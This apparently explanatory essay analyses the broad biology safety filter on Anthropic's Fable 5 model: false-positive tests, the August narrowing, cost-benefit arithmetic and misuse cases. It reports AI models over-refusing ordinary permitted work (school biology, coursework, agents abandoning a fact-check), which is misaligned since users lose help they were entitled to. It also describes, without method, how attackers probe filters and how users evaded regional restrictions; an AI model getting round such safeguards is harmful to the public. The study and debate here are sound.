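When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its new filter sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Earlier public models had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic explained that it wanted to release the model quickly and narrow the filter afterwards.

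Fable 5's new safeguards also covered cyberattacks, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities). Several published figures combine these subjects with biology, so it is hard to tell from them how the filter treated biology alone.

### What users saw

The effect of a block depended on the product. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically instead, and users saw a notice about the switch. Developers who had built their own software on Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason. According to Anthropic's system card, they got an answer from another model only if they had set up a fallback.

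Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers later versions, says that the conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back. If the user does, the conversation may switch to Opus again because it still contains the original request. The filter also checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so people can trigger it without typing anything about biology.

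This may explain some of the stranger complaints. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes fallbacks on a user's first message. It cites Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had silently switched models. If a disease modeller's project files discuss infections, the filter could react to them regardless of the message.

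By August, people were joking about the blocking. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes one observer as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It also reports that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task.

### "Less than 5%" of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be that low even if the filter blocked every biology question, because most people use Fable 5 for other things. Suppose 3% of sessions include a biology or chemistry request and the filter catches all of them, while the other safeguards trigger in 1% of the remaining sessions. The overall rate is then about 4%, but a biologist who asks about biology in every session gets a fallback in every session.

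The testing company Artificial Analysis found a higher rate, with fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index of AI ability, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That figure also covers all the safeguards, and benchmark tasks are not a sample of ordinary use.

The fallbacks to Opus made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. Testers could try to measure the model without Opus's influence, or measure what a customer would get, including refusals and fallbacks. They could not avoid the problem by testing Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

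### A test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test published under a pseudonym, is the most detailed public measurement of the early filter. The tester took 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The tester gave Fable 5 each question in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 then got the same questions.

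Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The safeguards on Fable 5 blocked 43, or 36%.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Some of the blocked questions would not help anyone make a weapon. One was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about which human senses depend on chemicals. A Blocked chemistry question was about how many phases of matter can exist in equilibrium in a mixture of three substances.

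The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose. In the four subjects related to biology, chemistry and medicine, the filter blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. If the tester had replaced philosophy with another biology subject, the overall rate would probably have been higher.

The tester also pointed out that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, the more sensitive subject. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because there were only 15 questions on each subject. If the filter were equally likely to block either subject, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. There is much stronger evidence that the filter blocked most school biology. It blocked all 15 questions, which suggests a true rate of at least 78% for similar questions, even allowing for chance.

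The tester used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and short exam questions differ from what people usually ask a chatbot. The test also covered only one product at one time. The tester warned that Anthropic can change the filter without changing the model, so the results describe the early filter, not the current one.

Many of the 43 blocks may not be false positives by Anthropic's definition, because its rules covered most biology. Under those rules, the classifier arguably should have blocked the four virology questions that got through, though they were harmless. The test is therefore better evidence of how broad the rules were than of how accurately the classifier applied them.

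When a question was blocked in this test, Claude Code returned an error saying the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, rather than passing the question to Opus 4.8. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job in which several AI agents work together. For people running such jobs, an error could cause more trouble than a slightly weaker answer.

### Withdrawal and return

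Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government intervened. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The government was probably more concerned about cyberattacks than biology, since Anthropic's announcement of the return discussed a larger safety margin in its cybersecurity filter.

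Access returned on 1 July. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reported new guardrails and mixed reactions from developers. The biology filter stayed very broad for another five weeks.

### The August revision

Anthropic introduced a narrower biology filter on 6 August, starting with its own apps and developer platform. The versions of Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were to get it later.

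Over several weeks, Anthropic took advice from internal and external experts and rewrote the rules in the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It then produced new training examples from these rules, retrained the filter and checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

Anthropic meant the new filter to let people ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and biology they were studying. It also expected doctors and other healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical work.

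Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram that divides requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless (the safety margin), and clearly harmless. At launch, the filter blocked the first two groups and a large safety margin. The revised filter still blocked harmful and dual-use requests, but with a much smaller safety margin.

The company also said the new classifier was better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The announcement does not show how much of the improvement came from this and how much from moving the boundary. Moving the boundary alone would probably let some dangerous requests through as well.

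### What the 85% means

In Anthropic's tests, the revision reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus by about 85% across its products. If the new filter still catches every research request that the old one caught, those requests made up at most about 15% of the original fallbacks, and two months after launch Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer the rest. If they made up more than that, the new filter misses some that the old one caught.

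A month later, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, described the figure more narrowly. It says the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 700 of every 1,000 original fallbacks were harmless elementary questions and the other 300 concerned research, removing 85% of the elementary ones would leave 405 fallbacks, a fall of about 60% in the total.

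Both statements can be correct if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions. This is plausible, because far more people ask about their health or their homework than about designing a drug. It would also mean that the general public got almost all of the improvement and professional biologists saw little change.

Even after an 85% reduction, the filter still blocks some elementary questions. The exam test suggests the early filter blocked nearly all school-level biology questions. If it blocked all of them, the revised filter would still block about one in seven. But the exam questions may not resemble those in Anthropic's tests, so the current rate could be quite different.

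According to Anthropic's help page, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, along with distillation and the development of frontier AI models. The page doesn't give the rates or specify whether they are shares of biology requests or of all requests. If 2% of all requests concern biology and the filter wrongly blocks a tenth of those, the rate is 10% by the first measure but only 0.2% by the second.

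Anthropic cites these low rates when it explains its billing rules. Customers pay for a request even if the biology filter stops it before Fable produces any output. Anthropic charges for these refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but the rule also applies to harmless requests blocked by mistake.

### What stayed blocked

The revision left dual-use research restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The revision also kept a smaller safety margin, so some low-risk questions would still get a fallback.

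The current help page is slightly less absolute, saying that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology requests may fall back to another model. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that answered them at launch, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.

### The missing error rate

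Anthropic did not publish a false-negative rate for either version of the filter. It said the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but that would be true even if the new filter missed ten restricted requests in 100 and the old one missed only one.

A useful report would give the share of restricted requests that each version missed, measured on the same set. It would count clearly harmful requests separately from dual-use ones, because missing a question about ordinary drug design is much less serious than missing a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic could publish these figures without revealing the requests.

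In its launch announcement, the company reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat its cybersecurity filter and had not found one, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The company gave no comparable results for the biology filter, so outsiders can see that the August revision made Fable 5 more convenient but cannot tell whether it made the model less safe.

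### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the revised biology filter. Requests about life-science research and development still went to Opus, and only vetted users of Mythos 5.1 could use the unrestricted abilities.

Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity restrictions more than its biology restrictions. It began letting Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. Partly as a result, the cybersecurity safeguards wrongly blocked 60% fewer requests. In biology, Anthropic made ordinary questions easier to ask but did not open comparable professional work to the public.

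Meanwhile, the model behind the filter had become better at biology. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories tested its designs for 12 targets and found that nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but had still not crossed the next biological risk threshold, CB-2, and it kept the restrictions on research biology.

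### Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the same division. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5.

Anthropic again concluded that its model had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but asked what result would have changed that conclusion. In one of Anthropic's exercises, teams with Mythos 5.2 worked on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within its 16-hour limit without the model. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated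 how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz thought the improvement was modest and doubted that such exercises would reveal a sudden change in advance. The broad filter is partly a response to this uncertainty, since Anthropic has kept it through three versions even though it didn't find that any of them crossed CB-2.

The filter seems to have little effect on some scientific work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap is well within the error Anthropic reported for this benchmark in September. An average over many sciences can still hide a large loss in biology, just as the figure for all sessions did at launch.

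On a test of protein design, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, between Mythos 5.1 at 79.1% and Mythos 5.2 at 85.1%. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. If its other biological abilities are also close to those of Mythos, sending Fable's blocked requests to it would protect much less than sending them to a clearly weaker model. This may be why Anthropic still uses the older Opus 5 as the fallback for biology.

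### Other companies' filters

OpenAI also filters biology requests, but the public comparisons with Claude predate Fable 5 and cover a much narrower range of questions. GPT-5.4 refused far fewer questions than Claude Opus 4 in SecureBio's test on pathogens especially open to misuse. This suggests OpenAI's safeguards were less restrictive on sensitive questions, though it does not show how either company's current models treat a student's homework. Google's safety framework also requires safeguards but does not determine how much ordinary biology they block.

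## Why block more biology than is dangerous?

AI developers disagree about how much biology to block. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology requests models refuse, some developers refuse broad categories out of caution, while others allow more and risk helping an attacker. Anthropic's earlier filters covered a narrow set of requests related to weapons, while its filters for Fable 5 covered most of biology.

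When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it no longer trusted a narrow filter because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. A narrow filter can work fairly well against novices who want to copy a known weapon, because they have to ask about that weapon. But a skilled group working on something new would mostly ask about research biology, as drug developers do.

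### One miss against many blocks

The main argument for a broad filter is that a request it misses could, at worst, contribute to a pandemic, while a student whose question is blocked loses a few minutes or gets a slightly worse answer. This argument can hold even if nearly everyone the filter blocks is harmless. Anthropic adds that some people would want to exploit a miss, and cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

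An unnecessary block is also easier to correct than a dangerous answer the filter failed to block. Anthropic can unblock the student's question next month, but it cannot take back an answer that has already helped someone build a weapon. It will also hear about unnecessary blocks quickly because users complain, whereas it may learn of a missed dangerous answer only after an attack, or never. A company that starts with too broad a filter is therefore more likely to discover its mistake in time to fix it than one that starts with too narrow a filter.

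### Harmful work that looks like research

Useful research can start with something dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims can therefore disguise their work as legitimate research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way" (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The microbiologist Susan Monarez warned in the same article that such people could "hide in plain sight".

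Researchers sometimes don't know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in a similar programme today could describe their work honestly to an AI model and still be helping to make a weapon.

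A filter that looks for signs of bad intent will mainly catch careless attackers. To stop careful ones, a company has to restrict the subject itself, including for people with good reasons to ask about it. But being unable to distinguish a vaccine developer from an attacker does not by itself justify refusing both, since the company could also treat them alike by letting the model answer both. Which policy is better depends on how many attackers there are and how much harm the model would help them do.

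### Room for the classifier's mistakes

A company can also set a wide boundary because its classifier makes mistakes. Suppose a perfect classifier would score every restricted request at least 60 out of 100, but the real one can be wrong by up to 15 points. To catch every restricted request, the company has to block everything that scores 45 or more. If a better classifier is never wrong by more than five points, the company can raise the cut-off to 55 and still catch them all. The safety margin should shrink as the classifier improves. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filter in August partly for this reason.

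Attackers look for requests that the classifier misjudges, which makes larger errors more likely. They can also learn which requests the filter catches, because users are notified when it switches models. Anthropic faced the same problem with a separate safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. It originally planned to weaken the model's answers without telling users, explaining that a hidden safeguard could be much narrower because people could not probe it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that users were furious and that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. The company said the visible safeguard would produce more false positives for a while. Mowshowitz thought it was still clearly the better choice, because users should not have to wonder whether a model is secretly giving them worse answers. Some of the breadth of Fable 5's biology filter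 may likewise result from telling users when it acts.

However, a wider margin helps only with requests that the classifier already scores as somewhat suspicious. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them as agents. The models often refused routine biology but missed many hazards the testers had concealed, because refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology. If the classifier scores a dangerous request as completely ordinary, lowering the cut-off a little will block more students without catching that request. The company would need a classifier that assessed the biology more accurately, or would have to block nearly everything.

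### An earlier release

A precise filter takes time to develop, and Anthropic says waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. According to the system card, the company prioritized its classifiers' robustness and coverage over their precision to launch sooner. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2026) that greater confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason the company released the model when it did.

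Mowshowitz argues that critics of the filter should have compared Fable 5 with Opus, not with an unrestricted Fable 5. Anthropic would not have released the model without restrictions, so users would have gone on using Opus for everything. Suppose people have a million sessions a day, the filter intervenes in 5% of them, and a precise filter would take another 60 days to build. An immediate release gives people the better model in 57 million sessions over those 60 days. In the other 3 million, they get help from Opus, which they would have used anyway. Biologists gain little, but they are no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the release.

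This is a good argument for a temporary filter, but it assumes that Anthropic had only two choices. The company might have been able to release the model with a moderately broad filter, or to start work on a precise one earlier. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (April 2025) had already warned that safeguards can take months to develop, and urged companies to build them before their tests showed that a model was dangerous.

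The argument also gets weaker with time. It can explain why Fable 5 blocked homework questions in June, but Fable 5.1 still restricted research biology in September, and that restriction can only be justified by the danger of the research itself.

### A cheaper false positive

A broad filter does less damage if a blocked user still gets an answer. Anthropic calls a fallback to Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Suppose an answer from Fable 5 is worth 10 points to a user, an answer from Opus is worth 9, and a refusal is worth nothing. Blocking a harmless request then loses the user one point with the fallback and 10 without it. With the fallback, the company could block ten times as many harmless requests for the same total loss to users.

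The fallback helps much less when only the stronger model can do the work. If Opus's answer is worth 2 points to a researcher, they still lose 8. A fallback works best when the two models are almost equally good at harmless tasks but differ greatly on dangerous ones. This is probably true of everyday questions about health and school biology, which Opus can answer well. It's less likely to be true of drug development, where harmless and dangerous work can require the same advanced skills.

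### The decision rule

These arguments depend on how likely a request is to be harmful and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, c the cost of blocking a harmless request, and L the expected loss from answering a harmful one. Blocking a request has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because it does damage only if the request is harmless. Answering the request has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is therefore better when

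pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (c + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should block only requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. If L is 99 times c, it should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If L is a million times c, the cut-off is about one in a million, so the company should block even a request that is 99.999% certain to be harmless. A very broad filter can therefore be rational if L is large enough.

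The rule also limits the argument that one miss could be catastrophic. L is an expected loss, the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that answering the request would lead to one. A trillion-dollar catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance gives an L of only $1,000.

### Ten harmful requests in ten million

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests and 10 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones will stop 9 or 10 harmful requests and block about 500,000 harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, only about one in every 53,000 blocked requests is harmful, even though the filter classifies 95% of each group correctly.

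By the decision rule, this filter is worth having only if L is more than about 53,000 times c. The filter lets through about 9.5 million harmless requests and, on average, half a harmful one, so about one in 19 million of the requests it allows is harmful. If L were more than 19 million times c, the company should block every request.

An 85% cut in false positives, the reduction Anthropic reported in August, would leave 75,000 harmless requests blocked. If the filter still caught 95% of the harmful ones, L would need to be only about 7,900 times c to justify the filter. If the narrower filter missed one more harmful request than the broad one, it would still be the better choice unless L were more than 425,000 times c, because it would block 425,000 fewer harmless requests. Anthropic has not published the miss rates needed for this comparison for Fable 5.

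The invented rate of 5% is high compared with the rates of narrow filters. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or 38,000 requests in 10 million. Anthropic later wrote that this refusal rate and the extra computation limited the classifiers' practical use.

### How the verdict depends on L

To show how much depends on L, suppose each harmless block costs $1 and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A filter that blocks 500,000 harmless requests then costs $500,000, and one that blocks 75,000 costs $75,000. The table shows whether each filter is worthwhile if it stops an average of 9.5 harmful requests.

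| Chance that answering a harmful request causes the catastrophe | L | Expected loss prevented | 500,000 harmless blocks | 75,000 harmless blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $9.5 million | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1 in 50 million | $20,000 | $190,000 | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1 in 1 billion | $1,000 | $9,500 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

Nobody can measure such small chances. In Righetti's careful estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic with AI help, the top of the 90% range was almost 90 times the bottom. An error that large in L would be enough to change the verdict in the middle row. So people can agree about how the filter works and how many harmless requests it blocks, and still reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

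The cost of each block matters just as much. At $100 each, the 500,000 blocks would cost $50 million, and the broad filter would not be worthwhile even in the top row. The narrower filter would cost $7.5 million and still be worthwhile there. An average of $1 might suit students and patients, but a lost day of laboratory work would cost hundreds of times as much. The company could therefore reasonably use a lower cut-off for the public than for known researchers.

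The example treats every harmful request as a separate danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* points out that harm from AI agents is unlikely to result from a single exchange. If all ten requests came from one project that needed every answer, blocking one might stop the project, and blocking the other nine would add little. If they came from ten projects that each needed one answer, each block could stop a different project. The company would therefore find it hard to define L for one request, let alone estimate it, without knowing what the other requests are for.

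### Only the added harm counts

L should include only marginal risk, the harm that the answer adds. If an attacker's chance of success is q₁ with the answer and q₀ without it, and a successful attack does damage H, then

L = (q₁ − q₀) × H.

Using q₁ alone would overstate the filter's benefit by including attacks that would happen despite it. Suppose a harmful answer appears to have an L of $1 million, but the attacker could get 95% of the same benefit from another company's model. The true L is then $50,000. In the example with 500,000 harmless blocks at $1 each, the filter becomes worthwhile at an L of $53,000, so here it falls just short.

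The alternatives to Fable 5 include Opus, because the filter offers Opus's answer instead. L therefore depends on how much more a harmful user could do with Fable 5 than with these alternatives. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give such a user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is correct, marginal risk may be a large share of the total. But the claim rests on Anthropic's own assessments, and it will stop being true once someone releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic should then recalculate L, even if its own model has not changed.

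If the fallback model that handles blocked requests becomes almost as capable as the main one, blocking a request hinders the user less but also protects the public less. A company can claim that the fallback is nearly as good for researchers and much worse for attackers only if it can show that the two groups need different abilities.

### Five cases of possible misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. Three cases concerned viruses and two toxins. The users had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had tried to disguise what they were working on. None of them had used Fable or Mythos.

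Anthropic's safeguards had mixed results. In one case, the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application, which led Anthropic to investigate a service that gave many researchers access to its models. In another, the classifiers limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help.

In the other three cases, the work went ahead with few obstacles. One user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said its classifier had worked as intended, because its purpose was to keep novices from making known weapons. The researchers were experts studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

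Anthropic could not determine whether anyone intended harm and did not claim that they did. Klein said Anthropic did not know whether the virus research connected with a military institute "was meant to be weaponised". Anthropic wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

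The company banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, enforcement and search for similar activity. In the grant application case, it also shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. The service regained access within days, and its developer changed it to send biology requests to more permissive models.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier could not allow the benefits of advanced biology while preventing the harm, because it could not reliably identify a user's intent. Anthropic wanted to combine filters for the most dangerous content with checks on users and institutions, and to keep enough data to investigate misuse. The cases support its view that a narrow filter is not enough, but they also show why it doesn't regard a broad filter as a permanent solution.

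These cases are weaker evidence that Fable 5's filter would have prevented the work. Since August, that filter has sent blocked biology requests to Opus 5, the model that drafted the virus grant application. A similar user who turned to Fable 5 today would probably get Opus 5 instead and lose only whatever extra help Fable 5 could give. The case of the researcher confined to older models better supports using a fallback, because the difference in ability was much larger. However, the estimate of how little the weaker models helped comes from Anthropic itself.

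### Koblentz's reply

Anthropic gave the report to some outside experts before publication. One of them, the former US defence official Andrew Weber, went well beyond Anthropic's claims when he described the cases to The New York Times as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious in an interview with Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). He called biology "multi-use", because the same research can serve civilian science, commerce, defence or attack. He said the pathogens in the cases were all endemic somewhere and already public health threats, so studying them was "not suspicious on its own". He said a link to a military institute also proved little, since the US military too studies infectious diseases that could threaten its troops.

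Koblentz said it was impossible to determine whether and how the research was related to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' earlier publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence that their country had such a programme. Scientists might hide their identities because they are doing secret weapons work, or because they are in a blocked country and want the same tools as everyone else. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, agreed that the innocent explanation was possible in these cases.

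Koblentz's reply makes p harder to estimate from the cases, because anywhere from zero to five of the five worrying projects Anthropic found could be harmful. A separate review of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If even this group was mostly harmless, harmful projects are probably a tiny share of all biology users' work.

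A tiny share doesn't rule out a broad filter, because the decision rule can favour blocking requests that are almost certainly harmless. But if Koblentz is right, the rule must also give more weight to c. Some of the blocked scientists may be studying diseases that are killing people in their own countries, and slowing their work could also lead to deaths. To tell the two groups apart, Koblentz would need to know who the researchers were. Most of that information is missing from the text of a typical request, so a broader classifier would not provide it.

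### If the danger grows gradually

Most of the arguments for a broad filter apply whether the danger grew gradually or crossed a sudden threshold. In either case, one miss can do far more harm than one unnecessary block, and harmful research can resemble legitimate research. A classifier's error rate also doesn't depend on how quickly the danger grew.

AI Frontiers argues for filtering because risk may build gradually. Each new model may add too little danger to prompt a response while the total becomes serious, which it compares to a frog in slowly heating water. It recommends applying filters by default and lifting them for researchers who pass vetting. Even imperfect filters would make misuse harder, and the delay would give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and prepare other defences.

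The frog comparison also shows a problem with counting only marginal risk. Suppose each new model gives attackers 20% more help than the best one already available. A single company may not have enough reason to block that help, because its own filter would change little, but after ten releases the total will be about six times as large. The companies could prevent a large increase if they all acted together, so a filter that would make little sense for one company alone could be justified as part of an industry standard or a law.

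Gradual risk does not justify every broad filter, however. Under the decision rule, the cut-off for p should roughly halve each time L doubles, so if L rises smoothly, the filter should widen smoothly too. Anthropic went from blocking a narrow set of weapons-related requests on Opus 4.8 to blocking almost all biology on Fable 5. Danger alone would justify that change only if L had risen sharply between the two models. Anthropic did not claim that Fable 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, though Mowshowitz thought it had probably crossed the "real" one, meaning the danger that the formal definition tries to capture.

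The limits of Anthropic's classifier may also explain the broad filter. If Anthropic had no accurate filter for research biology, it could not widen the old one by a small, well-chosen amount. It may have had to choose between letting most research through and blocking nearly everything, so a small rise in L could have changed its choice. In that case, the shift to a broad filter would reflect the tools Anthropic had in June more than how quickly the danger had grown, and Anthropic should narrow the filter as its tools improve, even if the danger remains the same.

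The case for starting broad and narrowing later depends more on the possibility of a sudden rise in danger. If danger rises slowly and shows early signs, a company can start with a moderate filter and tighten it when the signs appear, with little harm in the meantime. If the first sign could be a successful attack, waiting is much riskier. This matters even if a sudden rise is unlikely, but someone who is confident that it won't happen has less reason to accept hundreds of thousands of unnecessary blocks. Early signs of misuse are also hard to see, as Anthropic's five cases show, so even a gradual rise might not give the company enough warning.

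The fallback argument depends on how much less capable the fallback model is than the main one. If AI improves gradually, the gap is likely to be small, but small differences can add up over a long project. In the earlier example of a five-stage project, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each stage with the fallback model and a 60% chance with the main one. The chance of completing the whole project is then about 3% with the fallback and 8% with the main model. Denying the attacker the better model would prevent more than half of the successes, even though neither model had crossed a sudden threshold.

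## What does broad blocking cost, and does it stop anyone?

The case for a broad filter assumes that unnecessary blocks do little harm and that blocking a dangerous request does some good. Critics dispute both, arguing that broad filters hinder patients, students and scientists with good reasons to ask about biology, and that anyone who wants to do harm can use another company's model.

### Who gets blocked

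In June 2026, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, by an anonymous biologist, complained that Fable 5 blocked questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. Since the August revision, the filter mostly burdens professional researchers, including drug developers. But critics seem to have rarely named a drug project that it delayed, so the size of that burden is hard to judge.

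One of the best-documented cases involves Turner, who studies the dangers of AI and has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years. Turner's AI agents were fact-checking a review of biosecurity tests and had worked well until the subject matter led them to refuse to finish. Turner warned readers that mistakes might remain. Nearly every model Turner tried refused, so the case is evidence about biology safeguards in general more than about Fable 5's filter.

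The filter also made it harder for outsiders to evaluate Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, saw Fable 5 refuse nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions at launch. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93% and ranked second when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, but scored 56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Separately, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to use its private questions because Anthropic required every Fable 5 user to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

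Anthropic justifies the filter by saying that the model is unusually capable in biology, but the filter stops most outsiders, including these evaluators, from checking that claim on the model they can use.

### One block can end a long task

An AI agent may need hundreds of answers to finish a job. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design project ends the project rather than making the result worse. If a filter has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking each step, a 10-step project has about a 60% chance of finishing, and a 20-step project about 36%. A fallback model would let many of these projects continue, but developers who build their own software have to set one up themselves.

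The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. A filter that catches only a small share of an attacker's requests could still stop most long projects, unless the attacker switches to another model after the first block.

Weidener and colleagues also tested whether models that refuse more are better at telling sensitive work from harmless work. They wrote 141 research prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group described the same task but concerned different proteins, ranging from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Given the same prompts, the 19 models had refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%.

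The researchers scored each model with Youden's J, which is normally the share of restricted requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts, so its extra refusals mostly affected less sensitive work. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which the researchers took as a sign that the refusals came from standard safeguards around the models rather than case-by-case reasoning.

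### Tests that count both errors

A test of refusals is most useful when it includes both requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. *BioTIER* puts 398 high-risk requests and 144 harmless ones directly to the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* gives AI agents 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard. LatchBio, a biology software company that helped create that test, later ran 73 of the test's tasks through six safety classifiers that anyone can download, and published the results in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*.

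| Test | Systems | High-risk or hazardous requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BioTIER* | 52 models | 5.6% to 96.4% | About 0% to 24% |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | 16 combinations of model and agent software | 1% to 62% | 7% to 74% |
| LatchBio | The classifier that caught the most, out of six | 76% | 55% |

In *BioTIER*, Anthropic's models were the strictest on both high-risk and harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the high-risk requests but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98% of them. The harmless requests it refused were mostly about subjects close to the boundary, which SecureBio had included on purpose, so an ordinary student would probably meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

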